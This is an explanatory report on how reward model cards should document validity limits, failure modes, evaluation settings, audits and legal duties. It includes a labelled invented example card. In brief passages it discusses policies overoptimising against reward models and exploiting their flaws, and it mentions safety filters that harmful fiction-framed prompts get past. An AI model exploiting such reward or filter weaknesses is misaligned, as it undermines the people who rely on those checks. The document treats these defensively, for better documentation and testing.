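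New prompts take a lot of work to produce. For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues took about 70% of the prompts from unreleased questions that people had asked chatbots. They checked the prompts for overlap with 20 other benchmarks, then cut about 3,000 candidates to fewer than 1,900, partly by hand. RewardBench 2 is also harder than the first version, so the lower scores on it don't measure contamination. A better clue is that scores on the two benchmarks agreed less closely for other developers' models than for those Malik and colleagues had trained. They suggest that some developers may have fitted their models to the first version. RewardBench 2 is public as well, so a model card should state whether the developer finished collecting training data before the benchmark came out.

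Artefact-removal tests are the easiest way to check a model with open weights. They would be more persuasive than Wang's single test if researchers chose several edits in advance and tried them on models from many developers. But once an edit is well known, a developer can make the test ineffective by adding edited prompts to the training data.

A small developer that cannot afford new prompts or a private test can still report its model's score after removing the test items that matched the training data. If a reward model scores 93.1% on RewardBench's 2,985 items and gets 99% of 673 matched items right, its accuracy on the rest is 91.4%. The model card should give both figures and describe how the developer searched for matches.

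## Writing down validity limits and known failure modes

Someone choosing a reward model may spend ten minutes on its card, even though a developer who has run tests like these may have hundreds of results. That reader needs to know whether the model suits their prompts, their policy and the way they plan to use the scores. Eight fields can cover this if the developer says, for each condition, whether the reward model did well in a test, did badly, or has not been tested. If an entry is blank, the reader can't tell whether the developer skipped the test or left out a result they disliked.

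### Supported and unsupported uses

The list of supported uses should specify both the task and what the user will do with the scores. NVIDIA's 2025 card gives the use case as labelling a response with a reward score, which describes the model's output but not how to use it. A reader can't tell whether NVIDIA recommends the model for grading, best-of-N or reinforcement learning, where the same errors do very different amounts of harm.

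Unsupported uses need their own field, with a reason for each, so that users can distinguish a use they should avoid ("Not for reinforcement learning, because quality fell with both test policies") from one they should test first ("Not for reinforcement learning, because we have not tried it"). Without this field, users may learn that a use is unsupported only after the model damages their policy, as Skywork's smaller 2024 model did to one built on Llama. Amironesei and Dunietz (2026), in *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), point out that stating an out-of-scope use can reduce risk, because it may stop someone from using the model that way by accident.

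### Languages, domains and input lengths

*M-RewardBench* (2024) tested open and closed reward models in 23 languages and found a significant gap between their performance in English and in other languages. Scores were higher in languages with more available data and when the test items were better translated. Part of the measured gap may therefore come from the translations.

An English score is a poor guide to other languages, so the card should give a separate score and number of test items for each language, and likewise for each domain. A list of "supported" languages without scores, like the one on NVIDIA's June 2026 card, doesn't show that anyone tested them.

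A user needs to know the length of the longest input the software accepts, the longest in the training data and the longest in the tests. NVIDIA's 2025 model card gives the first two but not the third. Reporting accuracy for different input lengths is even more useful, because a single score for inputs of "up to 8,000 tokens" may come almost entirely from short ones.

### Policies and degree of optimisation

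This field lists each policy the developer optimised against the reward model, along with the policy's base model, the optimisation method, and the highest N or KL tested. It also gives the recommended limit and what happened beyond it. Without the policy's name, users can't tell whether their own policy comes from the same family, and a mismatch can ruin the result.

The documentation should also state how many rounds of selection a limit on N covers. Some developers draw several responses per prompt, keep the best, train the policy on those and repeat. Suppose they draw 8 each time and the policy learns to reproduce the selected responses exactly. The best of 8 responses from the new policy is equivalent to the best of 64 from the original, and a third round raises this to 512. A developer who never draws more than 8 responses at a time could therefore exceed a limit of N = 64 without noticing.

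### Evaluation conditions

Developers rarely publish enough detail for others to repeat a test. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 102,000 published results for 5,816 AI models and checked which settings were reported with them. Of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting. The maximum output length was missing from 95.6%, and the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, was missing from 93.9%. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, both the developer and an outsider had published results. The outsiders reported 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers reported none.

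Missing settings make it hard to explain conflicting scores. In 94 of 181 cases where several organisations reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold. Some of these differences may be noise, because the threshold doesn't account for sampling error.

A reward model card needs a slightly different list of settings. A scalar reward model generates no text, so temperature doesn't affect it, but its score can depend on the prompt template, the numerical precision, the attention implementation and how the software truncates long inputs. For a generative reward model, the developer should also list the temperature, the maximum output length and the rule that converts the written verdict into a score.

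NVIDIA's example code for its 2025 model shifts the raw scores so that the highest is zero, then raises anything below −50 to −50. The reward is therefore 50 whether "Yes" beats "No" by 60 points or by 70. Someone who leaves out the −50 limit will get different rewards in these cases and may rank responses that NVIDIA's code treats as ties.

The choice of prompt can reverse a conclusion. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Fairness Failure in Generative Models is an Evaluation Problem*, had a language model write about men and women who were Christian or Muslim. Stereotyped words appeared at a rate above 5% for all four groups when the model continued a story, and below 5% for all four when it wrote a memo for a personnel department. With a 5% threshold, a tester's conclusion would depend on which format they used. The experiment covered one language model and no reward models,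 but a generative reward model also writes its verdict in response to a prompt. The developer should publish the prompt template, and preferably results from a second one.

### Known failure modes

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face. Of these, 498 had a model card and 376 had safety-specific fields. But the safety sections often consisted of warnings that could apply to any model, such as "may generate harmful content". These don't help readers choose between models because they don't describe the failures the developer had seen or the conditions that caused them.

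A useful entry describes the type of input, how often the reward model gets it wrong, what harm follows, and one example with its scores. It should give both the error rate on inputs of that type and how often a policy produces them. Suppose a reward model prefers a wrong answer with an invented reference to a correct answer without one in 22% of test pairs. If only 2% of a policy's answers contain invented references, the flaw has little effect on ordinary grading. The developer should measure the second figure again after optimisation, because selection for high scores may have made such answers much more common.

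Labels such as "high severity" mean little unless they are tied to a particular use of the reward model. For a chatbot, the developer can give an example of what a user would see and state how many points the flaw adds to the score. When scores usually differ by several points, a flaw that adds 0.1 points will seldom decide which answer wins, but one that adds 3 points often will. People using the reward model can also use the example to check quickly whether a later version still has the flaw.

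### Whose preferences the labels reflect

A reward model learns from the judgments of particular people, or of another AI model used in their place. The model card should say who these people were, where they lived, what instructions they followed and how often they agreed. NVIDIA's 2025 card says that people wrote up to three assessments for each of 77,564 training responses, but the main card doesn't say who they were, so a developer in India can't tell whether the model learned what Indian users would consider a polite refusal.

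A reward model's base model also affects which answers it favors. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In one comparison, the same developer had trained two reward models on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the one built on Llama to variations of "Freedom".

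Across 27 positive versions of the question, the Llama models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", higher than the Gemma models did, and words about relationships, such as "friends", lower. With 27 negative versions, such as "the worst thing ever", the pattern reversed, as it should if the models differ in values and not just in vocabulary. The effect was medium-sized (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43).

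Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the Llama and Gemma language models before any reward model training, and again in reward models they trained themselves on identical data. They call it "surprisingly durable". They tested one-word answers to abstract questions, so the size of the effect in ordinary conversations, such as those about career advice, is uncertain. But a card that describes only the annotators omits a known influence on the scores. It should also name the base model and state whether anyone has compared the reward model's values with those of one built on a different base.

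### Date, version and change log

Every result needs the model version it came from and its test date. Otherwise an old result looks current, like the October 2024 ranking that still appears on Skywork's card. The card also needs its own version number, which Amironesei and Dunietz require, because a developer may correct the document without changing the model.

The change log should record what changed, why, and which tests the developer reran. If a new version adds training data on mathematics and the developer reruns only the mathematics tests, the chat results apply only to the old version. The same is true of earlier results when someone else trains the model further and publishes it. Under Chae and colleagues' template, a card's safety findings apply only to one release, and developers of modified models must update or replace the card.

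### Matching claims to evidence

A claim should not go beyond what the accompanying test supports. If the test does not fully support the claim, the developer can still report the result but has to reword the claim to match it.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Wording if the evidence falls short |
|---|---|---|
| "Ranks first on this benchmark" | Score with its interval, date, and an interval for the lead over the next model | "Scored 93.1 ± 0.9, too close to two other models to rank them" |
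| "Robust to paraphrases" | A margin fixed in advance, and an upper bound on the loss that lies below it | "Accuracy fell by 2 points; the test can't rule out a loss above the margin" |
| "Suitable for policy training" | Independent measurements of quality during optimisation, for named policies | "Not tested for policy training" |

A score's uncertainty interval should reflect what the developer wants to claim. If the claim is about accuracy on new questions of the same kind, the interval should treat the benchmark's items as a sample, in which some are much harder than others. In its report AI 800-3, NIST recommends considering generalised linear mixed models, which estimate each item's difficulty and each AI model's ability. NIST tried them on 22 language models and three benchmarks, and says they often measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. A small developer can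 start with the simple formula for sampling error.

The rule also has to cover the release announcement and the summary at the top of the card. Many readers will see only those, so a carefully stated limit further down won't correct a headline claim of "robust".

### An example card

Heron-RM-4B is an invented reward model. Its developer could fit the main results on one page.

| Field | Entry (all names and numbers invented) |
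|---|---|
| Model | Heron-RM-4B, version 1.2; scalar; built on Marsh-4B |
| Supported uses | Grading English chat answers in conversations of up to 4,000 tokens. Best-of-N up to N = 64 with Marsh policies, for one round of selection |
| Unsupported uses | Longer conversations: low accuracy. Best-of-N with Delta policies: no clear gain. Reinforcement learning and code: not tested |
| Languages, domains and lengths | English chat up to 4,000 tokens: 88.0% ± 1.4 (2,000 pairs). English chat, 4,000–8,000 tokens: 74.0% ± 6.1 (200 pairs). German chat: 81.0% ± 3.4 (500 pairs, version 1.1). Everything else: not tested |
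| Policies and optimisation | How often people preferred the selected answer to a random one, at N = 16, 64 and 256. Marsh-8B: 57%, 60%, 53%. Delta-7B: 52%, 53%, 47%. 500 comparisons each, ± 4.4 |
| Evaluation conditions | Template file chat-v3; 16-bit numbers; default attention program; software drops the oldest turns beyond 8,000 tokens; ties count as errors. The sample pair should score 4.31 and −2.07, within 0.05 |
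| Robustness | Paraphrased prompts: accuracy fell by 1.2 points, upper bound 2.2 (2,000 pairs). Margin of 3 points, fixed on 4 May 2026 |
| Known failure mode | Invented references. Prefers a wrong answer with one to a correct answer without one in 22% ± 4.7 of 300 pairs. Marsh-8B's answers contain one 2% of the time at N = 1 and 9% at N = 64. Example: as the vitamin that prevents scurvy, "Vitamin D (Harlow, 2011)" scores 1.8 points more than "Vitamin C" |
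| Whose preferences | 60 contractors in the US and UK labelled 41,000 pairs, three people per pair; all three agreed on 64%. Influence of Marsh-4B's values: not tested |
| Version and changes | Card version 3, 2 November 2026. Model version 1.2 adds 6,000 training pairs on invented references, which cut that failure from 31% to 22%. All tests rerun except German |

The developer would also like to call Heron "robust to typing errors". In a test of 400 pairs, typing errors made the model lose 22 correct judgements and gain 14, so accuracy fell by 2.0 points. The fall isn't statistically significant (p = 0.24), but the upper bound on the loss is 4.5 points, which is above the margin of 3. The card could instead say:

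"Typing errors reduced accuracy by 2.0 points on 400 pairs. The true loss could be as large as 4.5 points, so we do not claim robustness to typing errors."

The same percentages in a test of about 2,500 pairs would have brought the upper bound just below 3 and supported the claim.

A user with a Delta policy can see from this card that Heron probably won't help them. Someone with a Marsh policy can use it for best-of-64 and should add a check for invented references. A developer who wants to use it for reinforcement learning knows they will have to run the first test themselves.

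### Existing formats

Amironesei and Dunietz's draft, published in July 2026, comes closest to a general standard for model cards. It is voluntary. NIST plans to submit the final version to the committee that represents the US in international AI standards. The basic template has eight main fields, and only the one that identifies the model is required. A default profile adds more detailed subfields. Chae and colleagues propose a longer "safety card" for models with open weights. The table compares the default profile and the safety card with the eight fields described above.

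| Field | NIST draft, default profile | Chae and colleagues' safety card |
|---|---|---|
| Supported uses | Recommended | Strongly recommended |
| Unsupported uses | Optional | Strongly recommended |
| Languages, domains, lengths | Domains optional; no separate field for language or length | Safety in certain domains; a box to tick if safety across languages is untested |
| Policies and optimisation | No field | No field |
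| Evaluation conditions | Method recommended | Test size, judge and date |
| Failure modes | Recommended in some cases | Strongly recommended, with a list of what nobody has tested |
| Whose preferences | Annotators recommended, in a linked dataset form | Human or AI feedback, and models that influenced the training |
| Version and changes | Card version compulsory; change log optional | Card version and date of last update |

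Robustness results and confidence intervals are also optional under the default profile. An open reward model's card could conform with little more than a description, a version number for the card and a licence. The draft also defines a model as only its architecture and parameters, although a reward model's scores can also depend on a template and a scoring rule, which are part of neither.

However, the draft lets anyone write a profile for a particular type of model. A profile can add fields, make optional ones compulsory and set conditions. A profile for reward models could therefore make the claim-to-evidence rule a requirement, for example by making the field for policy tests compulsory when a card recommends reinforcement learning. Writing a profile looks more practical than starting a separate standard.

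Chae and colleagues' card is stronger on a model's origins. It covers which other models generated the training data or judged the model's responses, which matters for a reward model trained on AI labels. But it makes quantitative safety benchmarks optional, on the principle of "provenance over benchmarks". This is the wrong priority for a reward model, because users can't tell from its origins how it will score paraphrases.

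Reuel and colleagues' Evaluation Cards describe test results, so they could supply the evidence that a model card links to. Software collects the details from existing sources, which saves developers from filling in another form. Each score has a path from a benchmark family down to a particular subset and metric, so a reader can see that a score comes from, say, coding questions alone. The software also flags missing settings and conflicting reports, and shows whether the developer or an outsider reported the score. It can't recover details that nobody published, and the median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation fields filled in.

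ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Machine learning (ML) model description framework* is an approved project to set out what model documentation should contain, but it is not yet a finished standard. ISO/IEC's *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025) is finished, but it classifies information about whole AI systems, not just models.

### Complete forms and weak tests

A developer can fill in every field of a documentation form and still show almost nothing. The form for NVIDIA's older Nemotron-4-340B-Reward has an answer on every line, but the answer under performance metrics is "Accuracy, Throughput, and Latency", with no values. The form also gives the output as a list of nine numbers on one line and five on another. Software that measures completeness would miss these problems, and Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that their completeness score measures "adequacy not rigor".

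Chae and colleagues discuss a related worry, safetywashing, in which a company publishes figures that make a model look safe without making it safer. They argue that selective disclosure is harder to sustain when the model card, usage policy and licence all have to be consistent. Consistency helps little here, because the three documents can match even if nobody has tested the reward model properly.

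A form is more useful when it asks "What was the largest loss the test could not rule out?" instead of "Has the model met quality standards?" Developers can easily answer yes to the question about standards, but the question about loss requires a number, which will be large if the test was weak. No form can prevent a developer from choosing an easy perturbation or inventing the figures.

Longer forms can be less informative. Chae and colleagues cite legal research which found that compulsory disclosures, such as privacy notices, often fail to inform people and can crowd out more useful information. They reply that model cards have readers with more expertise, and they warn against overwhelming developers with items, though their own template has dozens of boxes to tick. Experts also skim, so putting the supported uses, the limits and the worst known failure first would help more than adding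 more fields.

### Disclosure and misuse

Amironesei and Dunietz warn that documentation can help people attack or misuse a model, and that more detail can increase this risk. They say that releasing information useful to both honest users and attackers can require "careful judgment", but they give no rule for deciding whether to release it.

For most reward models, the main threat is the policy being trained, which finds flaws by trial and error whether or not the model card lists them. The developer running the training needs the card to know which failures to look for. Leaving out a known failure therefore harms the developer more than it hinders the policy.

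People can exploit a reward model too. If a company uses one to decide which training data to buy, a supplier who knows about Heron's weakness could insert invented references into bad answers. Leaving the failure out of the documentation gives limited protection when the weights are public, because the supplier can search for weaknesses directly. Christian and colleagues scored every one-word answer in a model's vocabulary, and anyone with the weights can do the same. Secrecy works better when the reward model is private and outsiders can score only a limited number of responses.

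A reasonable rule is to publish the type of failure, its frequency, its severity and a harmless example, but to withhold text that reliably triggers a dangerous result. A developer might write that a reward model used as a safety filter overrates harmful instructions framed as fiction, without printing a prompt that gets a working recipe past it. They could give the full test set to users who need it to check a fix. Similarly, Chae and colleagues ask in their template for the success rate of attempts to bypass a model's safeguards and the type of bypass that worked, but not for the prompts.

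## Who should check the claims

The developer is the only source for the claims in the example card for Heron. A reader can see that the paraphrase test met its margin, but can't confirm that the developer fixed that margin on 4 May or that it reported every test it ran. Only someone other than the developer could verify those two points.

Such checks are rare for AI models in general. Reuel and colleagues found that only one party had published a result for 98.2% of the model-benchmark combinations in their collection, so readers have no second result to compare it with.

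### Six possible checkers

| Checker | Access | Competence | Independence | Cost | Power to correct a card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Everything | High | None | Low | Can edit it at once |
| Benchmark maintainer | Open weights or submitted scores | High on its own test | Good, unless it also trains reward models | Low per model | Can flag a leaderboard entry |
| Hosting platform | Card and open weights | Mixed | Fair, but it wants developers to upload | Low for checking forms, high for testing | Can label or remove it |
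| Academic tester | Open weights | High | Good, unless a rival employs the tester | Hours to weeks of work | Publicity only |
| Paid auditor | Whatever the contract allows | Mixed | Weaker if the developer pays | High | Depends on the contract |
| Regulator | Can demand private records | Often limited | Good | High, paid by the public | Can order changes |

Developers often find their models' faults before anyone else, but they choose when to disclose those faults. Skywork, for example, reported its 2024 models' poor results on restyled answers only in a report on their successors, where the comparison made the new models look good.

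The best-known outside check of a reward model came from a benchmark maintainer, Lambert, who flagged models trained on Skywork's contaminated dataset. But maintainers see only their own benchmark, and they often rely on scores that developers produce themselves, as RewardBench did with Skywork's scores.

Hugging Face could reach far more cards, since most open reward models appear there. From 2023 to 2025 it ran the Open LLM Leaderboard and evaluated submitted language models itself under the same settings. However, there is no known case of it correcting a robustness claim in a reward model card. Its card template includes sections on risks and limitations, but Chae and colleagues note that they are optional. They also found that a model's downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how much its card covered safety and governance. Users therefore don't seem to be pushing developers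 towards better cards, and requiring a few fields could do more than market pressure has. Software could check that the fields are present, but not that the numbers in them are right.

Academic testers have produced most of the evidence on how reward models fail. Zang and colleagues tested 26 reward models without needing the developers' help. But researchers choose tests that are new enough to publish, so nobody is obliged to repeat them on the next version. Researchers also can't change a developer's model card. Outsiders aren't always disinterested either, since Wang, who tested Skywork's V2 models, works for NVIDIA.

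A paid auditor can sign a confidentiality agreement and examine private data, which matters for claims like Skywork's comparison with human judgements. There is no known published audit of this kind for a reward model. Regulators have the strongest powers. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has used its powers over an AI accuracy claim, but it is not known to have used them against the publisher of a reward model.

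The cost of a check depends mostly on the claim. Renting a data-centre graphics processor costs a few dollars an hour, so almost anyone can afford to rerun a benchmark on an 8-billion-parameter model. A claim about policy training costs much more to check. Suppose each training run takes eight processors a full day. Training two policies three times each would take 1,152 processor-hours, or about $3,500 at $3 an hour. Collecting 4,000 human comparisons at $1 each would bring the total to about $7,500. A university might pay that once for an influential model, but not for every release.

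### Legal duties for a separate release

Most current AI laws don't cover a reward model that a developer publishes on its own.

| Law | What it covers | When it applies | A separately released reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 15 | High-risk AI systems | December 2027 or August 2028 | Only as part of such a system |
| EU AI Act, Article 25 | Suppliers to high-risk systems | With the rules above | Sold models yes, openly licensed ones probably not |
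| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Models with broad abilities | Since August 2025 | Usually not |
| California SB 53 | Very large models | Since January 2026 | Almost never |
| New York RAISE Act | Very large models | January 2027 | Almost never |
| Illinois SB 315 | Very large models | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Almost never |
| US FTC Act | Deceptive commercial claims | In force | Possibly, if a business publishes it |

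### The EU AI Act

The strictest documentation rules in the EU's AI Act apply to high-risk AI systems, such as software that marks exams or screens job applicants. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the instructions for such a system must state the accuracy and robustness that its provider has tested and users can expect. They must also describe "any known and foreseeable circumstances" that could affect these figures, along with risks from foreseeable misuse. A reward model card that met this standard would have to include most of the validity limits and failure modes that developers now leave out.

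Whoever provides a complete system is responsible for testing it and writing its instructions. If a company builds an essay-marking product around a free reward model, the company has this responsibility. The reward model's developer does not, because it didn't publish the model for that purpose.

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, but it sets no figure. It also instructs the European Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods (*Article 15*, online copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu). Providers were supposed to have technical standards to follow by now, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The rest are still in development. That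 delay is one reason the EU postponed the high-risk rules through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as education and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products.

Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, anyone who supplies an AI model, tool or component for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access the provider needs. The 2026 amendments added the words "AI model", so the rule very likely applies to a company that sells a reward model for essay marking. It's less clear whether the rule covers a reward model used only to train the system, since the finished product doesn't contain it. But the Act refers to models "used or integrated" in a system, which could include training.

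The supplier rule exempts tools and components that anyone can get under a free and open-source licence, unless they are general-purpose AI models. The exemption doesn't mention other AI models, but *Recital 89*, an explanatory passage of the Act, refers to "AI components other than general-purpose AI models", which suggests that an openly licensed reward model would qualify. The recital says that lawmakers should encourage developers of such components to publish model cards, but doesn't require publication. Some licences may not qualify for the exemption. Chae and colleagues found that 61.4% of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face had permissive open-source licences, while 17.8% had custom licences with rules on acceptable use, such as Meta's Llama licence. A reward model built on Llama may have to carry Meta's terms, and a regulator might not accept them as open source.

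Article 25 also covers people who turn an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one. The original provider must then tell them about "known limitations and failure modes", unless it has clearly stated that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. One sentence can therefore remove the duty to disclose failures. That sentence would still help users if it kept them from trying the system where it fails.

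### General-purpose models

A reward model could also come under the Act as a general-purpose AI model. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that meets both criteria still doesn't qualify if it can do only a narrow set of tasks. The Commission's examples of such narrow models include ones that transcribe speech or play chess, but no reward models.

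A common estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × training tokens. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 7 × 10²³ operations,

about seven times the threshold. A scalar reward model built on Llama starts with all of that training, but it outputs a number instead of language, so it should fall outside the definition. A generative reward model writes text, and if it can judge answers on almost any subject, it is harder to call narrow.

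Even then, the reward model's developer usually wouldn't count as the provider. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who modifies another company's general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Suppose a developer trains the Llama model on 40 million preference pairs, with 1,000 tokens for each response and its prompt. That comes to 80 billion tokens and about 4 × 10²¹ operations, which is 0.5% of what Meta used and less than a sixtieth of the limit. But a company that builds a generative reward model on its own language model may already be the provider of the underlying model.

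The EU AI Act's duties would only partly help a reader judge a robustness claim, because none of them sets a standard of evidence for the word "robust". Providers must document for the authorities how they trained and tested the model, and explain its capabilities and limits to companies that build on it. They must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source providers are exempt from the two documentation duties unless the model poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026, but its guidelines aren't legally binding.

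### California, New York and Illinois

The three US state laws on advanced AI are even less likely to apply. DLA Piper (2026) describes them as very similar in scope and substance, except that only Illinois requires audits. Under the Illinois law, a "frontier model" is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the heaviest duties fall on developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million (Cooley, 2026).

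The compute and revenue thresholds leave out nearly everyone who publishes a reward model. Training the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 took about 1/140 of the compute threshold. NVIDIA easily exceeds the revenue threshold, but its March 2026 reward model falls far short of the compute threshold. That model uses 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters for each token, and Alibaba trained the underlying Qwen3 model on about 36 trillion tokens. This comes to roughly 5 × 10²⁴ operations, a twentieth of the threshold, and NVIDIA's own training would have added little. The companies most likely to exceed both thresholds, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, mostly don't publish their reward models.

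The Illinois law wouldn't settle many robustness claims even if it applied. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer must publish a report. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* lists the report's basic contents, none of which are test results: a website, contact details, release date, languages, output types, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, a developer can put all this in a model card, and the law encourages but doesn't require disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice.

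The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that large developers have until 1 January 2028 to publish a safety framework and start annual audits. A company that crosses the threshold later gets 90 days, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the framework requirements. A laboratory could pass the audit with a badly overrated reward model if its framework didn't mention reward models.

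Wilson Sonsini reports that the Illinois and New York laws leave enforcement to the state and expressly rule out private lawsuits, while California lets covered employees sue over retaliation for whistleblowing. A developer who ruined a chatbot by trusting an exaggerated model card would have to sue on other grounds, such as breach of a contract with the seller.

### Advertising law and the Workado case

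US advertising law covers claims about models of any size. The FTC Act prohibits deceptive practices in commerce, and under the FTC's long-standing policy a business must have a reasonable basis for an objective claim, such as a figure, before advertising it.

The FTC applied this rule in 2025 to Workado, an Arizona company that sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. Workado advertised that the tool was 98.3% accurate, that it worked on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard, and that its training data included blog posts and Wikipedia. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, the company had neither built nor tested the model. It had taken a free model from Hugging Face that students in Norway had made for an undergraduate thesis. The students had trained it only on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT.

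The students had tested their model on academic and other text and published the results. Workado based its claim on the results for academic text, although most of its customers were checking marketing copy and other everyday writing.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy that Workado advertised | 98.3% |
| Students' best accuracy on non-academic text | 74.5% |
| Share of AI-written, non-academic text that the model detected | 53.2% |

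The FTC wrote that the tool would do "barely better than a coin toss" at detecting AI-written marketing copy. That comparison is a little unfair. If the 53.2% and 74.5% figures came from the same test, with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model must have recognised about 95.8% of the human texts, because (53.2 + 95.8)/2 = 74.5, while a coin toss would get only half of them right. But the advertised figure was about 24 points too high for the customers' kind of text. Quoting a reward model's score on English chat for its use on German stories is the same mistake.

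The FTC's final order forbids Workado from making claims about the effectiveness of any AI detection product unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" when it makes them, and requires the company to keep that evidence. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) adds that the evidence must be sufficient in quantity, quality and timeliness. It also says that within a day of making a claim on a web page, Workado would have to post a statement there describing the evidence for it. This requirement would suit model cards well.

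The FTC's remedy against Workado was late and mild. The company's claims appeared from about November 2022 to June 2024, and the FTC issued the final complaint in August 2025. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025) notes that the settlement included no payment, though each later violation could cost up to $53,088. The firm also says the standard of evidence for AI performance claims is still developing. Developers therefore can't yet look up how many test pairs the FTC would expect.

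The FTC took no action against the students, who had reported results separately for each kind of text. The agency's evidence against Workado also came from what the students had disclosed. Nothing in the complaint suggests that a free research release with honest results would be at risk.

A dishonest free release is a harder case. Offering a product for free doesn't protect a business. Workado's tool was free until September 2023, and the complaint also covers claims from that period. If a company gives away a reward model to attract customers for its chips or paid services, the FTC could argue that its claims about the model affect commerce. The FTC's authority over universities and other non-profits is much narrower. The rule probably also wouldn't cover a student who overstated a result in a thesis, because a thesis isn't normally an advertisement.

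Advertising law is also hard to apply to vague praise, because US courts usually treat statements such as "the best coffee in town" as opinion that nobody would take literally. A developer could defend "excels" or "robust" the same way, but not "98.3% accurate". The law may therefore put more pressure on developers who give a number than on those who avoid one. Platforms and buyers can correct this by giving no weight to robustness claims that are left undefined.

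### Auditors and who pays them

The main 2026 proposal for auditing AI companies, *Frontier AI Auditing* by Miles Brundage and colleagues, was published in January and concerns the largest developers. It defines a frontier AI audit as a check of a company's safety and security claims by outsiders who have access to information that isn't public. It proposes four AI Assurance Levels, from audits of particular systems over a limited period to continuous checks designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The levels stop a company from presenting a brief, shallow audit as equal to a deep one.

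Reward model cards need the same distinction, because "independently tested" could mean that someone reran one benchmark. A simpler scale would be enough:

| Level | What the auditor does | Access needed | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reruns the published tests | Weights and evaluation conditions | Wrong scores and missing settings |
| 2 | Tests the model on new items | Weights and a private test set | Scores that depend on familiar items |
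| 3 | Inspects training data and records of earlier tests | Private files | Contamination and unreported failures |
| 4 | Trains policies and measures their quality | Weights, computing power and human judges | Overoptimisation |

These levels cover different risks, so the fourth doesn't replace the third. An auditor who trained two policies might find no problem and not discover that the developer had hidden a failed test on a third policy. The card should list every level the auditor completed and link to the full report, including the results the developer disliked.

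Payment is the weak point of most audit schemes. Under the Illinois law, each developer hires its own auditor every year. McDermott reports that the bill sets criteria for independence, including a financial one, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* says it also sets rules for auditors' access and publishing the results. But an auditor with no other tie to a developer may still hope to be rehired the next year.

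An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much an auditor's independence can matter. Factories there chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues reported in 2013 that these auditors systematically recorded emissions just below the legal limit when the true levels were usually higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers instead assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements. Auditors in this group were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then cut their pollution.

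The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the effect came from payment alone. The result probably applies best to the first two levels of a reward model audit, where a second team can repeat the measurement cheaply, as in Gujarat. Repeating policy training runs costs far more, and the results can differ even when everyone is honest. A central fund and random assignment would matter more for audits that rely on these runs, because it would be harder to prove that an auditor had been too generous.

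No fund exists to pay for checking claims about reward models. Companies that train chatbots with other people's reward models have the most to gain from one, and could pay a fee in proportion to their use. A government or a foundation could pay for the checks on models from universities.

### Dividing the work by use

The more harm a wrong claim could do, the more outside checking it should get and the more power the checker should have to act. Most of the work can stay with people who already have the access and skills.

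| Use | Developer's part | Outside check | Who acts on a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research, with no claim of robustness | Known failures and a list of missing tests | None required | Developer corrects the card |
| Grading or filtering | Scores for each item and all evaluation conditions | Benchmark maintainer reruns the scores | Maintainer flags the entry, and the platform labels the card |
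| Best-of-N in a product | Quality at several values of N | Product's developer repeats the test on its own prompts | Product's developer lowers N or changes the model |
| Training a widely used chatbot | Policy training results | Chatbot's developer tests its own policy, and an auditor it didn't choose checks the results | Chatbot's developer stops the release; FTC if it misled customers |
| Part of a high-risk system in the EU | Limits and failures in a form the provider can use | System's provider tests the whole system | EU authorities |

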